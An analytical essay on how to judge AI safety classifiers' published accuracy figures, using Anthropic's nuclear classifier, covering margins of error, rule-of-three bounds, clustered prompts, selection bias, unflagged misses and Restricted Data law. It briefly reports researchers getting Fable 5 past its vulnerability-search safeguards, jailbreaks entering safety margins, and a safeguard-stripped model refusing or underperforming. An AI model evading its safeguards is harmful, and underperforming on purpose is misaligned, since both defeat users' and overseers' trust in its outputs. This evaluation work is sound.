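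The total number of prompts narrows the possible counts further. FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts, and the number of mistakes must be whole. Eleven mistakes would fit the published percentages only if the total were below 300. Twelve would fit totals from 312 to 319, including 229 to 233 concerning prompts. For example, suppose there were 231 concerning prompts and 85 benign ones, and the classifier's only mistakes were 12 missed concerning prompts. It would then have caught 219 of the 231 concerning prompts (94.8%) and classified 304 of all 316 prompts correctly (96.2%). These counts are a reconstruction, and Anthropic may have used others. Thirteen mistakes in about 340 prompts would also fit, but the margins of error would barely change.

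The mix matters because it determines the accuracy a useless program would get. A program that flagged every prompt in the reconstructed test would be right on 231 of 316, or 73%, so the 96.2% is an improvement on 73%, not on zero. On real traffic, the useless program to beat is one that never flags anything. If 10 conversations in a million were concerning, that program would be 99.999% accurate.

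The same classifier can also have quite different accuracy figures depending on the mix of prompts in the test. With recall of 94.8% and no false positives, it would score 97.4% on a test with equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, and 99.7% on a test with 5% concerning prompts (both figures are calculated). Anthropic's actual mix lowered its headline figure, which it could have raised just by writing more benign prompts.

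### The margin around 94.8%

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in the set Anthropic used, and that result is certain. People who quote the figure usually want to know how the classifier would do on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has the wider margin of error, because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score.

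The textbook 95% margin for a percentage is 1.96 standard errors either way, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions. For 219 out of 231, this gives a range of 91.9% to 97.7%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages follow a bell curve when the sample is large, so it works badly for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

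They recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true recall r that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of r. This method calculates the standard error from each candidate r, while the textbook formula uses the observed score. As a result, the Wilson interval never extends past 100% and never has zero width.

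For a classifier that catches 219 of 231 concerning questions, the Wilson interval for recall runs from about 91% to 97%. A Bayesian interval that assumes at the start that every recall is equally likely is almost the same. At 97% recall the classifier misses one concerning question in 33, and at 91% it misses one in 11, so the miss rate is uncertain by a factor of three.

Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 28 of 30 requests for extremist propaganda (93%), with a Wilson interval of 79% to 98%. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had used equally hard questions, the gap between OpenAI's 93% and Anthropic's 94.8% would be no evidence of a real difference.

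Anthropic's post gives no margin of error for any of its figures, which is normal for the field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The omission is still a little odd, since an Anthropic researcher had written a guide to the subject nine months earlier, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which advises putting the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

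### No errors on 85 benign prompts

The 0% false-alarm rate is the most striking of Anthropic's three figures, and it rests on the fewest prompts. The textbook formula is no help here because a score of 0% has a standard error of zero. The resulting margin of error of zero would imply that 85 prompts had proved that the classifier never raises a false alarm.

A better method starts from the chance of a clean result. Suppose the true false positive rate is f. A benign prompt then passes unflagged with probability 1 − f, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest f that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this probability 5%:

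(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign prompts would still make no mistakes on a test of 85 such prompts about one time in twenty.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and for 85 prompts it also gives 3.5%.

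Medical researchers have used this reasoning for decades, because a small trial often ends with no cases of the side effect they fear. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. They also repeat an older warning that finding no false negatives in a diagnostic test can lead to "unreasonable optimism", particularly when the sample is small.

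Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as one age group or one sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The nuclear test can be examined in the same way. Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. If the 85 benign prompts were split equally among those three areas, with about 28 in each, the upper bound for any one area would be about 10%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten harmless conversations about nuclear medicine would still make no mistakes on 28 medical prompts about one time in twenty.

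The bound is a worst case, though. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. The classifier's true false positive rate may be thousands of times lower than 3.5%. A test of 85 prompts can't distinguish between these two rates, which would produce very different numbers of false positives in real use.

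### One million conversations

Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes" and doesn't say how rare. For illustration, this example assumes that 10 in every million conversations on the service are truly concerning. At a recall of 94.8%, the classifier catches 9 or 10 of them. The number of false flags depends on the false positive rate across the other 999,990. In the table, 3.5% is the upper bound calculated above, the lower rates are assumptions, and the remaining columns follow from these figures.

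| False positive rate | Chance of a clean result on 85 benign prompts | False flags per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 35,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 43% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 10 | 49% |

A classifier in the top row is close to useless by itself, since a reviewer would have to read about 3,700 flagged conversations to find one that mattered. In the bottom row, about half the flags are correct. Anthropic could have reported zero false positives for either classifier. Even a classifier with a 1% false positive rate, which would flag more conversations than its reviewers could handle, had a 43% chance of producing no false positives in the test.

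Even if the assumed base rate were raised to 1,000 concerning conversations per million, which seems very high for nuclear weapons, precision at a 3.5% false positive rate would still be under 3%.

The 35,000 figure is probably far too pessimistic for the real system. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear topics, where false alarms are most likely, while most people use a chatbot for other things. If 1% of conversations touch on anything nuclear and the classifier never flags the rest, the upper bound falls to about 350 false flags per million. Anthropic has also run the classifier on part of its live traffic, and its staff would have noticed tens of thousands of false flags. This is decent evidence against the top row, but Anthropic hasn't given the number needed to tell which row is right.

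Whether a given precision is acceptable also depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic passed the wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news to a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context was enough to clear them. A first filter with 9% precision is workable if a second check takes few resources. It would be much harder to defend if every flag ended the user's conversation.

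### How large a test would have to be

The rule of three also gives the number of test items a vendor needs to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below f, a vendor needs about 3/f benign items with no false positives. That means 300 items for a rate under 1%, 3,000 for a rate under 0.1%, and 30,000 for a rate under 0.01%. With one false positive, the 0.01% claim requires about 47,000 items.

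Carter and Woolson use the exact formula to plan trials in the same way, and one of their examples needs only seven patients. Up to 31% of people given a certain cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients in a row get an added treatment and none suffers this loss, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the treatment has brought the rate below 31%. A small sample is enough to rule out a risk that large, but a screening classifier needs a huge one. Concerning conversations are so rare that false positives would outnumber them even at a tiny false positive rate, so the test has to rule out tiny rates.

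Nobody will pay weapons experts to write 30,000 harmless questions, but a vendor can use live traffic to put an upper limit on its classifier's false positive rate, because false flags can't outnumber total flags. If a classifier flags 200 conversations per million (an assumed figure), its false positive rate on that traffic cannot be much above 0.02%, even if every flag was wrong. Anthropic must know the flag rate for the nuclear classifier. If it published that rate, readers would learn more about false alarms than they would from several thousand extra synthetic prompts.

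This shortcut doesn't work for recall, because the missed conversations are unlabelled and mixed in with all the others. Estimating a recall of about 95% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,900 concerning items (calculated), about eight times the reconstructed number. Showing that recall is above 99% takes about 300 concerning items with no misses. For nuclear questions, people with the right clearance would have to write or check the items.

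A vendor might use a language model for most of the labelling. Arawjo found that when researchers treat such labels as human labels, the resulting statistics often show differences that don't exist. For yes-or-no labels, closer agreement between the model and human raters reduced the problem but didn't remove it. He recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that measures the model's mistakes on a random subset with human labels and then corrects the overall result. The gain is modest, since when the model's scores track the human ones moderately well, 100 expert labels are about as informative as 150 would be without the model.

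### Prompts grown from a few examples

All these margins assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Anthropic generated its prompts from examples NNSA supplied, so many of them are probably variations on one another. A classifier that catches or misses one prompt will tend to do the same with its variations.

Miller corrects for this by treating related questions as a cluster. His formula takes the ordinary variance (the square of the standard error) and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If each cluster has m prompts, and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, every prompt has m − 1 siblings that each add ρ times a single prompt's variance. The total is the ordinary variance multiplied by

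1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

Anthropic hasn't said how many examples NNSA supplied. If 21 concerning examples were each expanded into 11 prompts, for a total of 231, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, and the 231 prompts are equivalent to about 58 independent ones. The Wilson interval for recall then widens from 91–97% to about 86–98%. If the same design effect applied to the 85 benign prompts, they would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the upper bound on the false positive rate would rise from 3.5% to 13%.

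A ρ of 0.3 isn't extreme. Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic models was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, a maths test with each question in ten languages. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test. The ρ for the nuclear prompts depends on how different Anthropic made the variations, which is impossible to judge without seeing them.

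Generating more variations does little good. With 21 originals and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 21/0.3, or 70, however many variations the vendor writes. Ten new examples from NNSA would help more than a thousand rewordings of the old ones.

Even cluster-adjusted textbook intervals can be too narrow when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found this in simulations of small clustered tests, where only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage at every sample size they tried. The 86–98% range could therefore be somewhat too narrow as well.

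### Keeping the best of several versions

Anthropic tested its classifier, refined it and tested it again. If it used the same prompts each time, the final score could be too high even if the refinements didn't improve the classifier, because a team keeps the version that scores best.

If a vendor builds ten versions of a classifier, all with a true recall of 92%, and scores each on 231 concerning prompts, luck alone will spread their scores around 92% with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would score about 94.7%. A vendor that reported this score would overstate the classifier's true recall by nearly three percentage points.

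This comes very close to Anthropic's 94.8%, but only because of the assumed inputs. Anthropic hasn't said how many versions it scored. Successive versions of one classifier also tend to make the same mistakes, so luck raises the best score less. If the ten scores had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would halve and the best score would average about 93.4%. But a team that studies the missed prompts and fixes them one by one can inflate its score by much more than luck would.

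Researchers have documented the same effect in public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, one such ranking, let companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows in simulations with up to 50 variants that a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival that submits only one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much of a winning score comes from selection and subtracts it. On one benchmark, Tau2 Airline, the leader's score fell by 3.07 percentage points, and five of the seven models ended up in the same top tier.

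Setting the threshold just above the highest-scoring benign prompt similarly understates the false positive rate. A new benign prompt of the same kind is as likely as any of the 85 in the test to score highest of all 86, so it has a 1 in 86 chance of crossing the threshold. The expected false positive rate on new prompts is therefore about 1.2%, although the test shows no false positives.

A single final run on fresh prompts would remove both kinds of inflation, but in the nuclear case it would probably take more of NNSA's time.

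### What a vendor would have to publish

Vendors do not yet have an accepted standard for which numbers to release with a claim like Anthropic's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which accompanied the US government's draft guidance on benchmark testing, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes both safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

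Five items would be enough to replace most of the assumptions above with facts:

- The numbers of concerning prompts flagged and missed, and of benign prompts flagged and passed. Every measure of performance on the test follows from these four counts, and Bowyer and colleagues show how to get a margin of error from them even for measures that aren't simple averages.
- The number of original examples behind the prompts, and a margin of error that takes the clusters into account. Miller recommends giving the number of clusters beside the number of questions.
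- How many versions the vendor scored on these prompts, and whether the final score came from prompts that no earlier version had seen.
- How the vendor chose the threshold, and whether the live system uses the same one.
- The number of flags per million live conversations, and how many in a random sample of those flags turned out to be truly concerning.

None of these would reveal a test question. NNSA might object to disclosing the number of originals if readers could infer from it how many topics the agency worries about, but a rounded figure would be nearly as useful.

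The live figures would also give a rough base rate. If the classifier flagged 200 conversations per million and reviewers found 5% of those concerning, it would have caught 10 concerning conversations per million. Dividing 10 by a recall of 94.8% suggests a total of between 10 and 11 per million. If recall on live traffic were only 50%, the total would be 20, and the classifier would have missed half of them.

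## Whether the test resembles real use

The range of 91% to 97% for the nuclear classifier's recall applies only to synthetic prompts like the ones in its test, not to a physics student's vague question or a user who spends an hour pretending to write a thriller. Judging whether the score holds for such people requires knowing who wrote and labelled the test questions and how the classifier performed on real conversations.

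### How a question gets its wording and its label

Test writers commonly start with seeds, a few example questions written by an expert. A language model then turns each seed into many variants, and an expert confirms the labels. Anthropic and NNSA roughly followed this pattern. Each step can introduce errors, which mostly raise the classifier's score.

Experts can only write seeds for the kinds of misuse they have thought of. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark (a standard test) of dangerous science questions, criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on templates and tests of factual recall that have little to do with real misuse. This criticism helps promote the paper's own benchmark, but it also applies to tests of screening classifiers. A classifier might score well by recognising the names of controlled materials, but miss someone who describes a stalled experiment without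 naming any materials.

The variants tend to be too easy. A language model told to write a concerning question will usually write an obviously concerning one, and Anthropic calls its synthetic prompts clear examples. Easy questions can hide a serious weakness. In the reconstruction of the nuclear test, the classifier caught 219 of 231 concerning prompts. Anthropic's published figures are compatible with a hypothetical split in which it caught all 200 prompts that asked about weapons openly but only 19 of 31 that were disguised. Recall would then be 94.8% overall but 61% on the disguised prompts. If half the concerning questions in real use were disguised, recall there would be about 81%.

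Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to look for a related problem in biology tests of AI models. This statistical method estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks were uninformative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. A vendor that has scored several versions of a classifier could run the same analysis and report recall on the hard questions separately.

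The generator may also share the classifier's blind spots. Both are often language models, possibly from the same company and trained on similar text. If that text doesn't include how smugglers talk about a controlled part, the generator won't write questions phrased that way, and the score won't reflect the classifier's failure to recognise them. Anthropic doesn't say what wrote its nuclear prompts.

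Safety training can further narrow the range of test questions a model writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that even a "helpful-only" version, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. A model that did the same when writing test questions would omit some of the most dangerous ones.

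A test can resemble real use more closely if the attacker is able to adapt. For its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic uses an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Such an attacker looks for weak points that a fixed list of questions might miss, but it is a language model and may not behave as a human attacker would.

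The last step, expert confirmation, can inflate a score if experts re-examine only the prompts on which the classifier and the expected label disagree. Suppose they review the classifier's 12 misses and decide that six were benign. Recall rises from 94.8% to 97.3% (219 of 225). Every correction helps the classifier, because the experts never re-examine the prompts on which the classifier and the label were both wrong. To avoid this, they have to review a random share of the agreements as well, preferably without seeing either answer.

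Some differences between a test and real use are unavoidable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and argues that evaluators should disclose such limits with their results. For a screening classifier, a useful disclosure would include the share of test prompts that were disguised, the languages tested, and the number of conversations with many turns.

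### Questions without an agreed label

Some questions can't be labeled correctly from their text alone. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask about that work in the same words. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

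A test writer has to choose whether to label each question by its topic or by the asker's intent. If a pharmacologist asks about a dangerous topic for legitimate reasons, flagging the question is correct under the first rule and a false positive under the second. Leaving such questions out of the test avoids the choice but also removes the cases where a classifier is most likely to fail.

Asking more experts doesn't necessarily produce agreement. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much the model helped with a catastrophic scenario, using a written scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches. They were rating a model's help rather than the danger of a question, and each worked through their own scenarios, which may explain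 part of the gap. Still, they disagreed despite having relevant training and a shared set of definitions.

A vendor can measure this kind of disagreement by having two experts label the same questions separately. The raw rate of agreement flatters them, because some agreement comes from chance. If each expert calls 73% of the prompts concerning (the reconstructed share in the nuclear test) and labels them at random, they will still agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

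(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two experts disagree on one prompt in ten, a classifier that scores 96% against one expert's labels could score quite a bit lower against the other's. Anthropic reports no measure of agreement for the nuclear labels.

The newest evidence on how far AI models diverge from experts comes from DualChem, a benchmark released in October 2026 by Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems. Scale developed it with the AI centre at NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, curated by experts and reviewed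 by evaluators with PhD-level knowledge. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found "significant" variation between the models' and the experts' ratings of dual-use severity. FedScoop doesn't quantify the gap or say whether the models rated severity higher or lower than the experts did. This matters because a classifier that rated severity too high would raise false alarms, while one that rated it too low would miss dangerous questions. It would also help to know how much the experts disagreed with each other. If they disagreed as much as the three chemists, some of the gap between models and experts is noise in the reference labels.

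DualChem tests general-purpose models rather than screening classifiers, so none of its results is a recall or false positive rate. The article also reports that models were about 50% accurate on the questions, with the best near 67%, but these figures appear to measure how well the models answered the chemistry, not how well they spotted danger. A vendor's classifier has usually been trained on written rules about what to block, so it may do much better than a model that rates severity without them. But it may not if the people who wrote the rules and the experts would disagree about the same questions.

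Scale also found that models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This gives some support for using a separate classifier, because the software can then act on the flag whether or not the chatbot would have refused.

### The nuclear classifier on live traffic

Anthropic found live traffic "more complex and surprising" than its test data, but concluded that the nuclear classifier still worked well on that traffic. It gave examples to support this conclusion but no counts.

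The false flags on conversations about Middle East news show that the false positive rate in real use is above zero, but how often they occurred is unknown. They also suggest that the benign test prompts included few or no questions about such news. The rate will presumably rise and fall with the news, so even a representative sample of one month's traffic could be misleading the next month.

The summarising step that cleared these flags supports Anthropic's claim that combining tools makes the whole system more precise. But it can't catch conversations the classifier missed, because it receives only those the classifier has flagged, and it can lower recall by clearing some that should stay flagged. If it wrongly cleared 5% of the genuinely concerning conversations it received, recall would fall from 94.8% after the first step to about 90% for the two steps together. Anthropic describes correct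 clearances and doesn't mention looking for wrong ones.

Anthropic's two-stage jailbreak classifiers have the same limitation, since a dangerous exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second.

The best live evidence came by accident. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, without knowing that the nuclear classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. Because the testers can't have written their prompts to suit the classifier, and the prompts went through the live system, the episode is good evidence that the classifier was properly connected and caught at least some deliberate attempts. To give a recall figure, Anthropic would have to say how many such prompts the testers sent and how many got past, which it could probably work out from the testers' records.

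### What reviewers of flags never see

A vendor that reviews only flagged conversations can estimate precision but not recall. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors biopsy only patients who screened positive, and so never find the cancers that the screening missed.

The table shows two invented services, each with a million conversations. Their classifiers flag 200 conversations each, and reviewers read every flag.

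| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, concerning | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged, benign | 190 | 190 |
| Not flagged, concerning | 1 | 90 |
| Precision | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 91% | 10% |

Reviewers at both companies would have identical records, so they could not tell which service they worked for, however carefully they read the 200 flagged conversations.

Anthropic faced this problem in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn and flag harmful biological content.

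It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That judgment depends heavily on Sonnet 5's recall, and The Next Web reports no review of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. A modest random sample of them wouldn't have helped much. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing concerning, the rule of three would put the upper limit at one concerning exchange in 1,000, or 133,000 among 133 million.

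The red-teaming transcripts could have been more useful. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them, a count obtained by subtraction. If Anthropic knows how many transcripts from those exercises contained harmful biology, dividing 378 by that number would give a rough recall figure, provided the flags were correct.

### Searching the unflagged conversations

The most direct remedy for verification bias is to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this fails when the base rate is very low. Suppose a service has the same 200 flags per million conversations, 10 of them concerning, and the classifier misses another 10. Its true recall is 50%. Reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged conversations have a 90% chance of finding none of the misses. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 misses per million, so recall could still be as low as 3%.

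Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no misses to show that there are no more than 10 misses per million, and therefore that recall is at least 50%. That is a rather weak claim, and at two minutes per conversation, supporting it would take 10,000 hours.

Sampling weighted by score makes better use of reviewers' time. Concerning conversations that the classifier missed are more likely to score just below the threshold than near zero, so reviewers read more of the conversations just below it. To correct for this, they count each concerning conversation they find as one divided by its chance of selection.

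Suppose that 1,800 of the unflagged conversations score just under the threshold and contain eight of the 10 misses, while the other 998,000 score low and contain two. Reviewers read half of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second, fewer than 1,900 conversations in all. On average they find four misses in the first group, and they count each one twice because they read only half the group. They almost certainly find none in the second. They therefore estimate eight misses and recall of 10/18, or 56%, which is close to the true 50%.

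But there is about one chance in 500 that the sample includes one of the two low-scoring misses. That single conversation would count as 1,000, and the estimate of recall would fall to about 1%. The method gives the right number of misses on average only because of these rare, extreme results. In an ordinary sample, the low-scoring group contributes nothing to the estimate, even though successfully disguised conversations, such as those that call chemical reagents food flavourings, would end up in that group.

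Reviewers can select test conversations with a tool other than the classifier, such as a model trained on different data or a record of suspicious account behaviour. This works to the extent that the tool and the classifier make different mistakes. They can easily make the same ones, as Anthropic's test of requests to find software vulnerabilities shows. Anthropic sampled real traffic using its own monitoring probes and had a language model grade it, so the wording is more realistic than that of synthetic prompts. But the first stage of the classifier system is also a probe, and a request that both probes miss would be neither flagged nor included in the test.

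Staff can plant known concerning questions in the live service and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 184 of 200, recall on the planted questions is 92%, however rare genuine concerning questions are. This method also tests the real threshold and the surrounding software, which a laboratory test may not. As with synthetic prompts, the weakness is that somebody has to write questions that resemble what a real attacker would send. The writers should therefore be people who didn't build the classifier and who get some time to study how it responds.

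A vendor could sensibly combine these methods, using planted questions to estimate recall on known kinds of attack and weighted samples to look for kinds that nobody thought to plant. Neither method will estimate recall on genuine weapons requests precisely if only a handful occur per million conversations.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it expected them to frustrate some users. It later said it wanted to stop blocking everyday questions, including those about interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course.

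The model was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July for an unrelated reason, so most users experienced these blocks for about five weeks before the 7 August update. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks (switches to the weaker model) by about 85%. Anthropic published no recall figure with that result, though it had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the classifier's new rules.

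An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests that the old one caught. Suppose the launch version caused 1,000 fallbacks, 20 of them on requests that it ought to block, and the new version causes 150. If all 20 are among the 150, harmless requests cause 850 fewer fallbacks and no additional dangerous requests get through. If only 10 are, the new version misses half of the dangerous requests that the old one caught.

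Anthropic was in an unusually good position to tell these apart, because the launch version blocked nearly all biology and so should have flagged nearly every concerning biology request. Anthropic could run both versions on the same conversations and review the 850 that only the old one flagged. Any dangerous request that only the new version missed would be among them, and 850 is few enough to read. This review wouldn't find requests that both versions missed. Anthropic says that it verified the new classifier's behaviour, and may have done something like this without publishing how many dangerous requests it found.

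The update could also weaken the classifier against jailbreaks without changing its recall on plain questions. Anthropic says in its explanation of the cyber safeguards that the safety margin also acts as a buffer, because a minor jailbreak may get someone into the margin without reaching the harmful content beyond it. Anthropic's August diagram shows the biology boundary moving closer to harmful content. A full account of the update would therefore need to include recall on both jailbreak attempts and plainly worded questions.

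Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to its system card. Its false-positive improvements are in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the new cyber classifier blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. The reference labels came from a language model, which decided which sessions were purely defensive.

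In the cyber chapter, Anthropic also publishes recall on harmful examples, which makes its claim of fewer false alarms much easier to assess than the similar claim in the biology chapter. Anthropic says the classifier "fully saturates" that test, meaning it scores at or near the maximum. A saturated test can still reveal a serious regression, but it is so easy that it can't show how close the classifier is to failing. The company also says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

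### Which mistakes become public

When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a harmless question, the user sees a notice, knows the question was harmless, and can post a screenshot. With enough screenshots, outsiders can identify which topics are wrongly flagged, but they can't calculate how often harmless questions are flagged.

Bans leave a record when users appeal them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports about 52,000 appeals from July to December 2025, of which the company upheld about 1,700, or 3.3%. That isn't a false positive rate, because classifier flags were only one of many reasons for the bans, and plenty of wrongly banned users presumably never appeal. But appeals can at least be counted, whereas people who get dangerous help from a chatbot have every reason to keep quiet about it.

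Outsiders occasionally find a miss. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards were supposed to stop it from looking for. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Even then, the parties could dispute how much the miss mattered. Anthropic argued that the behaviour lay inside the safety margin and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure measures recall against one known technique, so it can't be used as an estimate of recall against techniques nobody has reported.

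More often, the public hears about attempted misuse from the vendor. In September 2026 WDBO, a Florida radio station, covered an Anthropic report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such reports are valuable evidence that people attempt misuse, but they can't be used to calculate recall, because a vendor can only report the attempts it has found.

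## What secrecy rules let a checker see

Anthropic can publish much of what is missing from the nuclear figure, such as the prompt counts and the threshold. But US law on nuclear information determines who may have the knowledge behind the questions, so it affects who can write a test question, label it, run the classifier on it or learn the score.

### Restricted Data

The main category is Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes information that the government has declassified.

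Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Restricted Data is secret because of its subject, whoever the author is, so lawyers often call it "born secret". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), known as Part 1045, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether it should be.

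The phrase "born secret" slightly overstates the rule for private authors. The director can classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national security, and not if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. When a private person produces the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though it can leave out the details. If a physicist works out a weapon detail at home, for example, her notes fit the definition as soon as she writes them, but one of those two officials must still decide to classify them.

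Part 1045 also lists subjects that the department generally presumes to be unclassified or secret. The table pairs some of them.

| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of how nuclear material is produced | Details of the critical steps or components in producing it |
| Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapons |
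| Generic effects of nuclear weapons | Detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives |
| Civilian power reactors, except uranium enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors don't share or need |

Officials can depart from these presumptions, but a checker without a clearance could still use the left-hand column to write hundreds of benign questions at little legal risk. This would strengthen the weakest part of Anthropic's test, which probably had only about 85 benign prompts. The checker would still have to choose questions carefully, because the classifier sorts conversations by risk, and a question the lists treat as unclassified can come from someone trying to build a weapon.

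### Who can get access

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may see Restricted Data until the government has investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and determined that giving them access won't endanger national security. The government can grant access before completing these steps only if it finds that doing so is clearly in the national interest. People who pass must also receive training before they get access.

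Even with a clearance, a person needs a work-related reason, usually called a need to know, to see particular material. Agencies must apply the same limit to classification guides, which tell reviewers which specific facts are secret, even when a guide isn't itself classified. An outside expert checking a label would therefore lack the standard that the official reviewer used.

A company can apply for a permit to use some Restricted Data, but the permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) exclude Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. An auditing firm therefore could not use a permit to get nuclear test questions that contained weapons secrets. A government contract is more promising, because contractors' employees can get clearances, and agencies can authorise some of them to make classification decisions. A checker working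 under such a contract would be independent of Anthropic but would depend on the government for access and probably for payment.

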